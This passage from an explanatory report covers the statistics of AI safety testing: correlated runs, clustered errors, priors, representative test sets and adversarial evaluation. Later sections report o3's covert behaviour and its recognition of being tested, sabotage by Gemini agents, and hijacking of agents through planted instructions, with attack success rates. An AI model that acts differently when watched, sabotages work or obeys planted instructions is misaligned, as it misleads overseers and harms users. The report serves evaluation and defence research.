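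If all 1,000 outputs pass, the team can't estimate r, because there are no failures to show how they cluster. It can still base a claim on the number of cases. Fifty cases without a failure give an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate, whatever the correlation. Because every case passed all 20 runs, that bound also applies to the any-of-20 failure rate, which the average alone wouldn't show. Dividing 3 by 1,000 would give 0.3%, about a twentieth of the bound the evidence supports.

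### How large is the correlation in practice?

The best direct measurement comes from programming. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 recent coding problems to 16 models and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. An automatic judge marked every program. The correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, about 80% of problems had either five passes or five failures.

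Because of this correlation, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the one whose answers varied most. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3 where the models allowed it and caution that higher temperatures could give different results. Medical conversations may well vary more than code, so a team testing an advice assistant should measure r on its own cases.

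*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar pattern for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

### Cases that share a source

The same arithmetic applies when different test cases resemble one another, as with the 50 rewordings of one message about chest pain. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using school maths problems built from templates with changeable details. The score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between draws of 100 problems when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems were 10 variants each of 10 templates. The correlation between variants was about 0.74. If the chest-pain messages were as strongly correlated, all 50 would provide as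 much information as between one and two unrelated cases.

Qiu found a much weaker correlation, about 0.04, between programming tasks from the same software project. Even so, 40 tasks from only two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. A small correlation matters when the groups are large, because the design effect multiplies it by one less than the group size.

The simple formula also underestimated how much the spread in maths scores grew, by 13% to 21%. Qiu traced the error to the comparison test, which drew a large share of the available templates without repeating any, making its score unusually stable. Once the formula accounted for this, its predictions for new questions came within a few percent of the measured values.

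A team that has already run its test can allow for related cases with clustered standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted this method from the social sciences for the AI developer Anthropic. Here a cluster is a group of related results, such as the runs of one case or the cases from one template. With N results in total, the standard error is approximately

(1/N) · √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ci − s̄) )² ]

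where s_ci is result i in cluster c and s̄ is the overall average. The analyst adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If the results in a cluster tend to go the same way, their deviations accumulate instead of cancelling out.

The 50 emergencies from the previous section were each run ten times. Eight failed every time, four failed in half of their runs and 38 never failed, for an overall failure rate of 20%. At that rate, each case would be expected to fail twice in ten runs. The cases that always failed are therefore 8 failures above expectation, those that failed half the time are 3 above, and the rest are 2 below. The squares of these deviations total 8 × 64 + 4 × 9 + 38 × 4 = 700, so the standard error is √700/500, or 5.3 percentage points. Treating the 500 runs as independent would give 1.8 points. The 95% interval is therefore about 10% to 30%, instead of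 16.5% to 23.5%, and the 500 runs give about as much precision as 57 independent ones.

Miller found gaps of this size in ordinary benchmarks. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger than the naive one. In medical studies, the cluster is often the patient, and Shrestha and Dahal point out that ten lesions in one patient don't automatically count as ten independent observations.

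Clustered standard errors still need a fair number of clusters. Qiu tried a similar method, which repeatedly resamples whole groups from the test. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With tasks from two software projects, they did so 53% of the time, and with tasks from only one project they never did, because differences between groups can't be estimated from a single group. Clustered standard errors also shrink to zero when nothing fails. For average scores, Qiu raised coverage to between 93% and 98% by widening the ordinary interval using a correlation estimated from a separate pilot.

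### New cases or more runs?

If new cases cost nothing, one run of each would always give the most precise average for a given number of runs. In medicine, though, a doctor may have to write or check every case. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs per case under a fixed budget, which in terms of r is

m* = √[ (1 − r)/r × (cost of a new case)/(cost of a run) ]

Suppose a case costs $50, running and grading it once costs $0.50, and r is 0.5. The best number is √100 = 10 runs. With $5,000, the team could choose among these designs:

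| Cases | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 | 164 |
| 83 | 20 | 1,660 | 158 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 99 |

Ten and twenty runs per case are almost equally good, so the team doesn't need to know r exactly. A hundred runs per case would be no better than one, because the reruns would use up the money for half of the cases. For a bound based on no failures, even ten runs per case weaken the claim slightly, from 3.0% with 99 clean cases to 3.3% with 90.

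The choice also depends on what the team wants to know. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. A claim about patients who have yet to write to the assistant is about generalized accuracy, because it concerns new cases. If a hospital instead has a complete list of 40 fixed instructions that its system must follow, the cases aren't a sample, so only the within-case term matters and more runs reduce all the statistical uncertainty. An interval that treats all runs as independent would be wrong for both purposes. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, it was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

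Reruns are also the only way to measure any-of-k failure rates or to tell a case that always fails from one that failed by chance. Two or three runs per case are enough for a rough estimate of r, according to Zhou and colleagues, but per-case failure probabilities need many more. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates for safety prompts stabilized after about 20 to 50 runs each. When failures are rare, a stable estimate can still be wrong. A case that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 50 runs in a row, which would keep its estimate at zero throughout.

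Some newer methods divide the runs unevenly. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a small pilot to predict which tasks vary most and gives those tasks more of the remaining runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between repeated runs to narrow its intervals. On a coding benchmark, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the median interval was 30.6% narrower than under random sampling.

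*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents a method that stops sampling where estimates are already precise or stable. In nine trial settings, the method removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without changing the overall conclusions. Stopping early is riskier for a safety control, because a case that fails 30% of the time has a 34% chance of passing its first three runs. The method guards against this kind of problem by sampling more cautiously as measured performance nears zero. A team counting failures would need the same caution when its failure count is near zero.

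Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make results less variable, unless the aim is to study the model at that lower temperature. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, each chance above a half becomes 1 and each chance below it becomes 0. The within-case variance disappears, but the between-case variance triples, and rerunning the cases can't reduce it. The team would also be testing a different system from the one that patients use.

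### Hierarchical models

A safety test usually has several levels, with runs inside cases and cases inside types of emergency. Some types may have only a few cases. If the assistant passes all eight cases about sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), the observed failure rate is 0%, but eight cases are too few to conclude that it never fails. Using the average failure rate for all emergencies instead would discard the evidence from those eight cases.

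A hierarchical model makes a compromise called partial pooling. It treats the failure rates for the different types as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the data. Suppose the average rate across types is 5%, and the types vary by an amount that gives that average as much weight as 20 cases. The estimate for sepsis, which had no failures in 8 cases, is then (0.05 × 20 + 0) / (20 + 8), or 3.6%. If the types had differed more, the model would give the average less weight.

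Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built *HiBayES*, a framework of this kind, at the AI Security Institute for evaluations with little data, including those with fewer than 20 data points. It models the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), so that estimated probabilities stay between 0 and 1. They argue that Miller's formulas need more data than expensive tests can supply. Bowyer and colleagues found some support for this in simulations of clustered questions. With little data, the clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage. But the simulated data came from the same kind of model as the Bayesian analysis, which favours that method.

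The NIST work uses a related technique, generalized linear mixed models. For 22 language models on three benchmarks, it often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging. The extra precision comes from assumptions about how questions vary, and NIST says the result holds when the statistical model is well specified. Other fields have long used these models. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* calls them the standard approach to grouped data and describes how defence testers use them to allow for day-to-day changes in a system's performance.

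Partial pooling can make a dangerous weakness look milder. If the assistant fails three of its eight sepsis cases, the observed failure rate is 37.5%, but the same calculation reduces the estimate to 14%. That reduction is sensible if the three failures were mostly bad luck, but misleading if the assistant does handle sepsis badly. The team should therefore publish the raw count for each type beside the pooled estimate.

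A hierarchical model also doesn't settle what an overall score should mean. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 47% on 1,257 coding items and about 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average was closer to the reasoning score because that set was larger, while their model put the overall score midway between the two, which is right only if both kinds of task matter equally.

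Luettgau and colleagues also treat two systems as equivalent when one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A safety team shouldn't adopt that rule, because testing one system on very few cases would make its interval wide enough to contain almost any other system's.

### What a prior does to a clean result

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the failure rate before the test. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose average is a/(a + b). After x failures in n independent cases, the updated distribution is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The analyst can use it to calculate a value that, given the prior, the true failure rate has a 95% probability of being below. A 95% confidence bound doesn't support that statement, because its 95% describes how often the method would produce a bound above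 the true rate over many tests.

With 100 cases and no failures, the bound depends on the prior as follows:

| Prior | Average failure rate before the test | 95% upper bound after it |
|---|---|---|
| None (confidence bound) | n/a | 3.0% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 2.9% |
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 3.9% |
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 199) | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and hardly changes the bound. The optimistic prior cuts the bound to a third of its value. Under that prior, the team already believed with 95% probability that the rate was under 1.5%, and the 100 new cases lowered that figure only to 1.0%.

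There is a good case for using earlier evidence. If the previous version of the assistant passed thousands of similar cases, a uniform prior discards that record and treats a 90% failure rate as being as plausible as a 1% rate. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a prior at least makes such assumptions explicit, so others can criticise them. They recommend using mildly informative priors and checking before the analysis that the prior implies believable results. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian way to score repeated runs, also allows the prior to include earlier evidence when this is justified.

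Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors throughout. They accept that an informative prior can give narrower intervals, but point out that reliable prior information is usually unavailable and that an arbitrary choice introduces bias. This objection is stronger for a safety claim, because the developer who chooses the prior also wants the product to pass. The evidence behind the prior may also be out of date, since a change to the underlying model could create failures that the previous version did not have.

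An informative prior is useful for planning a test and deciding where to look for failures, but it is safer to require the system to meet the acceptance criterion without one. A developer who wants credit for earlier results can report a second bound that uses the prior and state how many clean cases the prior is worth. For example, a developer with 50 clean emergency cases would need a prior worth about 250 more to claim a failure rate under 1%, and a reviewer could then ask to see the records of those 250 cases.

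## What makes a test set representative?

The bounds in the previous section apply to real users only if the test cases resemble what those users will send. A team could run 3,000 emergency cases without a failure and learn little about its service if every case came from an articulate English speaker with textbook symptoms.

### The operational profile

Engineers describe the expected use of a piece of software with an operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a probability distribution over a system's inputs that gives each input's relative frequency in actual operation. The advice assistant's profile would describe who uses it, what they ask about, which words they choose and how many turns (messages and replies) they take, and how often each of these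 occurs.

If W_g is the share of use that falls in group g, and p_g is the failure rate in that group, the overall failure rate is

Σ_g W_g · p_g

The same system can therefore be reliable for some users and unreliable for others. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Someone with nine tasks of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers about 87% of the time, or about 59% if the proportions were reversed.

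Frequencies also show which faults are worth fixing. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

The profile should include wording because it can strongly affect a model's output. In an experiment that Zhao describes, changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved the accuracy of Llama 2, an older open model, by up to 76 percentage points. To turn such a result into a failure rate, a team would need to know how often its users write in each way.

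### From the profile to a test set

The team first defines the population and the unit it will count. In Zhao's example of a customer-support bot, the claim specifies the customers, the unit (one conversation about a disputed bill), how severe a failure must be to count, and an upper confidence bound that must stay below 2.5%. For the advice assistant, the population might be new conversations in the phone app in which an adult describes symptoms that a panel of doctors would send to emergency care. The team must also decide when a conversation ends, and whether a correct third reply makes up for a dangerous first one.

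Next, the team divides the population into groups, or strata, and estimates each group's share of use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends choosing groups whose cases are about equally difficult, estimating their shares from a usage log, and accounting for the uncertainty in those shares in the final claim. If a log of 20,000 conversations contains 200 emergencies, the estimated share is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 1.1%.

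The team then samples at random within each group. If it drew 1,000 conversations at random from all traffic, it would get only about 10 emergencies. An assistant that misses 20% of emergencies and makes no other mistakes would have a 13.5% chance of passing all 1,000. So the team oversamples emergencies, then weights each group's result by its true share of use. Statisticians call this stratified sampling.

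| Group | Share of traffic | Cases tested | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 1% | 500 | 100 | 20% | 0.2 points |
| Routine questions | 99% | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0 points |
| All traffic, weighted | 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.2% | 0.2 points |

Without the weights, the overall failure rate would appear to be 10%. The same correction works within a group. If strokes are 10% of real emergencies but 40% of the emergency cases in the test set, each stroke case counts as a quarter of a case and each of the others as one and a half. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of emergency that has no test cases.

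Oversampling emergencies makes the estimate of their failure rate more precise, but it makes the estimate for routine questions less precise. In this test, the 95% interval for the emergency failure rate is fairly narrow, at 17% to 24%. But the routine failure rate could be as high as 0.6% even though none of the 500 routine cases failed, and routine questions make up nearly all the traffic. The overall failure rate could therefore be close to 0.8% rather than the estimated 0.2%. A team that needs a precise overall rate has to test many more routine cases.

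### Why 20% and 0.2% both belong in the result

A person with chest pain needs to know that the assistant misses one emergency in five. Someone planning for the whole service needs to know that 0.2% of all conversations involve a missed emergency, which is 2,000 in a million.

The overall failure rate can also change when the assistant doesn't. If a heatwave doubled the share of emergencies to 2%, the overall rate would rise to 0.4%. If the company added a popular recipe feature that doubled traffic, the overall rate would fall to 0.1%, although just as many people would be in danger. The 20% failure rate in emergencies would stay the same in both cases, as long as the mix of emergencies did. With both figures and the 1% share, a hospital can work out its own rate. On a night-time advice line where 30% of users have an emergency, the assistant would fail in 6% of conversations.

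### What logs, experts and models leave out

Real logs are the best evidence of how people write and what they ask, but they record only what reached the old system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists work that is missing from historical records, including requests that users never submitted because the system was slow and difficult ones that operators sent elsewhere. The assistant's log would likewise omit the questions people stopped asking it after a bad answer. Privacy rules and technical limits exclude more conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so a medical team that applied the same exclusions would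 have no photographs of rashes in its test set.

Doctors can write cases about dangers too rare to appear in a log, and can state the correct response to each. Their cases omit whatever they didn't think of, and probably much of the vagueness and misspelling in real messages. The number of cases on a topic also doesn't show how often it comes up in real messages, since twenty cases about meningitis may reflect one doctor's speciality.

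A language model can easily produce thousands of cases, for instance by rewording a doctor's case in the style of a worried parent. Zhao warns that such variations need separate checks that the reworded message still calls for the same response and that users would plausibly write it. A text-similarity score can't establish either. "My chest hurts when I press on it" is close in wording to "my chest hurts when I walk uphill", but the second describes a more worrying symptom. Generated cases also tend to miss whatever the model rarely produces, which may include a patient's odd description of a stroke.

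Because these sources have different gaps, a team can combine them, taking frequencies and phrasing from logs, rare dangers from doctors and extra variety from a model. The team should label each case with its source, so that a high pass rate on generated cases doesn't hide a lower one on real messages.

### Near-duplicates and leaked questions

Logs contain many near-identical messages. If thirty people write "chest pain should I worry", the team can keep one copy and give it the weight of thirty. Keeping all thirty wastes test runs, and keeping one without the extra weight makes a common message count no more than a rare one. The team should also put near-duplicates in the same set, either development or testing, because a filter tuned on one of them will probably handle the others.

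Contamination occurs when test cases, or close copies of them, enter a model's training data. The model may then pass because it was trained on the answer, an advantage it won't have with new patients. Suppose 40% of a public test set has leaked, and the assistant passes all of those cases but fails 5% of the others. The test would show a 3% failure rate, but the rate for new patients would be 5%.

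Developers usually protect a test set from contamination by keeping its cases private. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes one of its biology test sets as uncontaminated because OpenAI and its partners wrote it and never published it. Outsiders can't inspect private cases, so a developer might let an independent body hold them. Private logs can also be contaminated, because conversations that users have released for improving models may later become training data. A team that tests on these logs should check whether they have been used for training.

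### Languages and patient groups

A representative sample contains few cases from small groups. If 5% of users write in Portuguese, a proportional set of 500 emergencies includes 25 Portuguese cases. Even if all 25 pass, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate for those users is 11%. According to the previous section's table, claiming a failure rate under 5% requires at least 59 cases with no failures, so the team would have to oversample Portuguese cases and weight them back to their actual share when estimating the overall rate.

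A team can't collect enough cases to test every combination separately. Five languages, four age groups and ten types of emergency make 200 combinations, which would need 11,800 cases at 59 each. The team has to choose the combinations where it has reason to expect problems, such as heart attacks in older women or sepsis in infants, and use partial pooling for the rest. Translating the English cases is an easy way to start, but translations into Portuguese, for example, may not resemble what Portuguese speakers write.

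User groups can also need different criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate tests for users under 18, with stricter limits on topics such as eating disorders. OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases and says the results don't estimate how often failures occur in typical use.

### OpenAI's sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) compares an updated GPT-5 model with the August version it replaced. The paper gives both estimates from real traffic and scores on deliberately difficult cases for the same set of hazards.

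| Area | Active weekly users showing signs | Messages showing signs | Safe replies on difficult cases, August to October | Estimated fall in undesired replies in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% to 97% | 80% |

The choice of unit alone changes the estimated prevalence of possible psychosis or mania by a factor of seven. OpenAI also warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect, and that small differences in method can change the estimates substantially.

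The 92% comes from more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI says that the error rates don't represent average traffic, so the 92% doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 8% of people who show signs of psychosis. Nobody can reweight the result to estimate the failure rate in real traffic, because there is no record of how likely each real conversation was to enter the set. The published traffic figures don't provide that rate either, because they give the fall in undesired replies without the starting rate.

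OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company built the difficult set around cases its existing models were handling badly. Such a set favours any newer model, which also skews the comparison between the two models. Suppose two models each fail 2% of emergency messages, but not the same ones. On a set made only of messages the old model always fails, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 98%, although neither is safer overall.

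OpenAI's improvement was probably real, since its estimates of undesired replies in traffic also fell, but the reductions in traffic sometimes differed from those on the difficult cases. Undesired replies about psychosis and mania fell by 89% on the difficult cases and by 65% in traffic. For emotional reliance, the reductions were 94% and 80%. For self-harm, they were similar, at 61% and 65%.

Clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found that the newer model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgments, so it was sometimes unclear whether a reply was safe.

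In later results, performance fell on difficult cases but improved on real traffic. In OpenAI's November 2025 score table, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.785 on difficult emotional-reliance cases, down from 0.812 for its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that early measurements on live users showed an improvement, with high statistical confidence. The difficult conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models, so they partly test whether a model can recover from a conversation that has already gone wrong. The August model's emotional-reliance score was 0.507 in October and 0.688 in November, so the tests may also have changed between reports.

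### Long conversations

Fixed scripts work less well as conversations get longer, because the scripted user can't react to what the new model says. By May 2026, OpenAI was also using simulated users who respond to each reply. GPT-5.5 Instant gave safe replies 99.9% of the time in simulated mental-health conversations, 96.3% in those about emotional reliance and 91.3% in those about self-harm. OpenAI calls these users realistic but adversarial, so these percentages also don't estimate how often the model replies safely in real traffic.

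OpenAI counts every reply in these conversations, whereas its standard tests judge only the last one. If the 8.7% of self-harm replies that are unsafe occurred independently at the same rate in every conversation, only 16% of 20-reply conversations would be safe throughout. If they were packed into as few conversations as possible, about 91% would be. A team that wants to know how often conversations are safe throughout should therefore count conversations rather than replies.

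Danger can also build up across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety-related facts from one conversation to a later one. In internal tests on difficult cases, the notes improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. A test set of isolated conversations can't measure a control like this, because the notes would always be empty.

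### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Suppose the advice assistant recognised 90% of test cases and answered all of those safely, but failed 5% of the others and 5% of real emergencies. The test would show a failure rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in real emergencies. Adding more cases of the same kind would narrow the interval around 0.5% without correcting the error.

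*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, shows how a model's awareness of being tested can make a measured improvement harder to interpret. Training reduced covert behaviour by OpenAI's o3 model from 13.0% to 0.4% across a range of tests. But the share of cases in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and according to a summary of the work, greater awareness probably caused part of the improvement. In a separate, experimental OpenAI training run aimed at capabilities, the rate of such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6%.

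These figures count only awareness that a model puts into words. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares such statements in a developer's safety tests with those in real traffic, and cautions that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Williams and colleagues therefore also asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify whole transcripts as tests or real use. The copies labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. They seemed to recognise the tests by exam-style questions and other obvious features of format. The copies were asked to identify tests, so their success doesn't prove that the model under test noticed it was being tested or acted on that.

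Unrealistic tests can also exaggerate failures. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an audit of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings, with fewer nudges to misbehave, reduced measured sabotage to almost zero. Most of this research concerns deception, sabotage and coding, so it is unclear how much realism affects tests of medical advice. There would be good reason to suspect an effect if scripted patients listed their symptoms like an exam question.

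### Replaying real traffic

The most direct remedy is to test on real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took random points in recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after the user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how the model would behave once released. After the release, the same graders checked real traffic to test the forecast.

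Graders flagged replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones, and all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values on real traffic. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's difficult prompts on the same categories. This is good evidence for preferring a representative set when forecasting a rate.

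The forecasts were still imperfect. For GPT-5.4, replay was no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. In the worst error, replay predicted that a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

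Real use is harder to copy perfectly when the system acts on other software. For example, a test of an assistant that books appointments can't let an unreleased model change real bookings. In a trial on coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the outside tools. Given the original conversation, the code files and examples of past tool responses, the second model produced results that another model could not reliably distinguish from real ones. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares the AI Security Institute's own coding sessions with invented scenarios to see whether the task or the setting reveals that the model is being tested.

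Outside testers rarely have a developer's logs. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Testers can therefore use old public logs to learn roughly which failures are common, but the logs are a weak basis for a precise claim.

Even recent logs go out of date. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that data from a small trial release also can't reflect later changes in use.

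If only the proportions change, the team can reweight its existing results, as in the heatwave example. But it needs new test cases when users start sending a new kind of message. For example, when a new weight-loss drug becomes popular, users may start describing side effects that no one had put in the test set, and the old pass rate wouldn't measure how the assistant handles them.

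## What does an adversarial test measure?

Even an up-to-date sample of real traffic contains few messages from people trying to defeat a control. Suppose the advice assistant has a second control, meant to stop it from coaching users to fake symptoms so that a doctor will prescribe opioids. Most users will never ask for this, but the few who do may rephrase the request many times. The team therefore writes 400 messages that try to elicit the coaching. The assistant complies with 20 of them, so the failure rate on this adversarial set is 5%.

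### Why 5% is neither the real rate nor a limit

Like OpenAI's scores on difficult conversations, the 5% doesn't estimate the failure rate in use. The real rate can be higher than 5%, even though ordinary users should be easier to handle than attackers. If one of the 20 successful messages works every time, anyone who copies it from a web forum will succeed every time.

The real failure rate can also be higher than the adversarial one, even when nobody is attacking, because testers only try the weaknesses they have thought of. Suppose the adversarial cases for the emergency control all disguise a heart attack as something milder, and the assistant fails 5% of them. It might also miss half the plainly worded messages about sepsis in infants. If those messages made up a fifth of real emergencies and the assistant handled all the others correctly, it would fail in 10% of real emergencies, twice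 the rate on the adversarial set.

An adversarial set can also exaggerate the danger. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 supposedly harmful requests that they had sent to Llama 2 and found that many were innocuous. One was a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests filed under prohibited political activities. A sensible answer to any of the other nine would still count toward a model's attack success rate.

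The failure rate an adversarial test measures can depend heavily on the set of attacks used. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a safeguard for the AI developer Anthropic's Claude models. The safeguard consists of separate models, called classifiers, that screen what users send and what Claude writes, and block content about forbidden subjects such as chemical weapons. Without classifiers, Claude gave away forbidden information in response to 14% of a sample of prompts from human attackers and 86% of a set of automatically generated attacks. With classifiers, the rates were 0.5% and just under 5%.

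Neither 14% nor 86% is a general rate at which Claude fails under attack. The two tests used different versions of Claude and covered different topics, but much of the gap probably comes from how each set of attacks was collected. The human attackers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers, so the replies no longer answered the original. For the generated set, the researchers had discarded any attack that failed against a model without safety training.

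### Three reasons to attack a control

A team may run an adversarial test only to find a failure and repair it. It should then search where it expects weaknesses, and a single success proves that one exists. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of attacks an existence proof and exempt it from most of their criticisms because it doesn't involve a claim about a rate. The number of successes is nearly meaningless for this purpose. A tester who finds one working message and writes 19 variations of it has 20 failures, but perhaps only one fault. Rerunning the original message would be more useful than writing the variations.

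Comparing two systems requires testing both under the same conditions. Even then, the result may hold only for the number of attempts tested. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. One attack succeeded less often than the other when each had a single attempt, but more often when each had fifteen.

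The third aim is to estimate how often an attacker would succeed, which requires specifying the attacker. The attack budget describes the attempts, time, skill and access that the test allows. For the opioid control, the team might choose a person with no technical training who has one evening, makes up to 100 attempts and can't see why the filter blocked a message. The target quantity is then the share of such a person's goals that the assistant would help with at least once. A professional with a month and automated tools would have a different success rate, which this result wouldn't predict.

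An early government experiment shows that repeated attempts can raise an attack's success rate. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, studied hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails, files or web pages that an AI agent reads. An agent is a model that can also act, for instance by sending messages or running programs. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

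That rise is smaller than it would be if every attack had the same 57% chance of working on each attempt. In that case, close to 100% of attacks would work at least once in 25 independent attempts. Some of the attacks must have had very little chance of working, so the agent was partly like system B, where repeating an attack doesn't change the result. The tasks also differed in seriousness, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends reporting the result for each task as well as the average.

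### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The easiest adversarial test to run is a fixed set of known attacks. Anyone can rerun it, it can compare two products on the same attacks, and it quickly shows whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability. A failure is serious because the attacks are already in circulation.

Passing an adversarial test means less each time the test is reused, because developers tune their controls to the attacks they know. At the extreme, a filter that memorised a test set of 400 messages about opioids would have a failure rate of 0% on that set but might let through a new message.

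Keeping some attacks out of development helps test whether a safety control works on unfamiliar ones. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, and the system with classifiers refused over 95% of them. That is good evidence that the classifiers had learned more than a list of known attacks. But these attacks were written before the test began, so the result doesn't show how well the system resists an attacker who can see what it blocks and change the next message accordingly.

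CAISI tested a new version of Claude against known hijacking attacks. The model resisted them much better than its predecessor, and the strongest attack succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

The design makes the 81% more credible than most such figures. The attackers developed their attacks on a random subset of the agent's legitimate tasks and measured their success on the rest, so they couldn't fit the attacks to the test tasks. Picking the best of several attacks after seeing the results may have raised the figure slightly, but nowhere near 70 points. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for.

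In 2025, researchers also adapted their attacks to a group of other published defences and defeated most of them, although the original tests had reported low attack success rates.

Competitions bring in more kinds of attackers than one laboratory can employ. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The entrants succeeded against every model at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include all attempts, even clumsy ones, so they are more useful for comparing the models than for predicting what a skilled attacker would achieve.

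The competition also showed how a fixed set of attacks can bias a comparison between models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was less likely. A test set collected from a weak system will therefore tend to make a stronger one look safe. A hospital comparing two assistants using old attacks should prefer attacks that have worked against a well-defended product.

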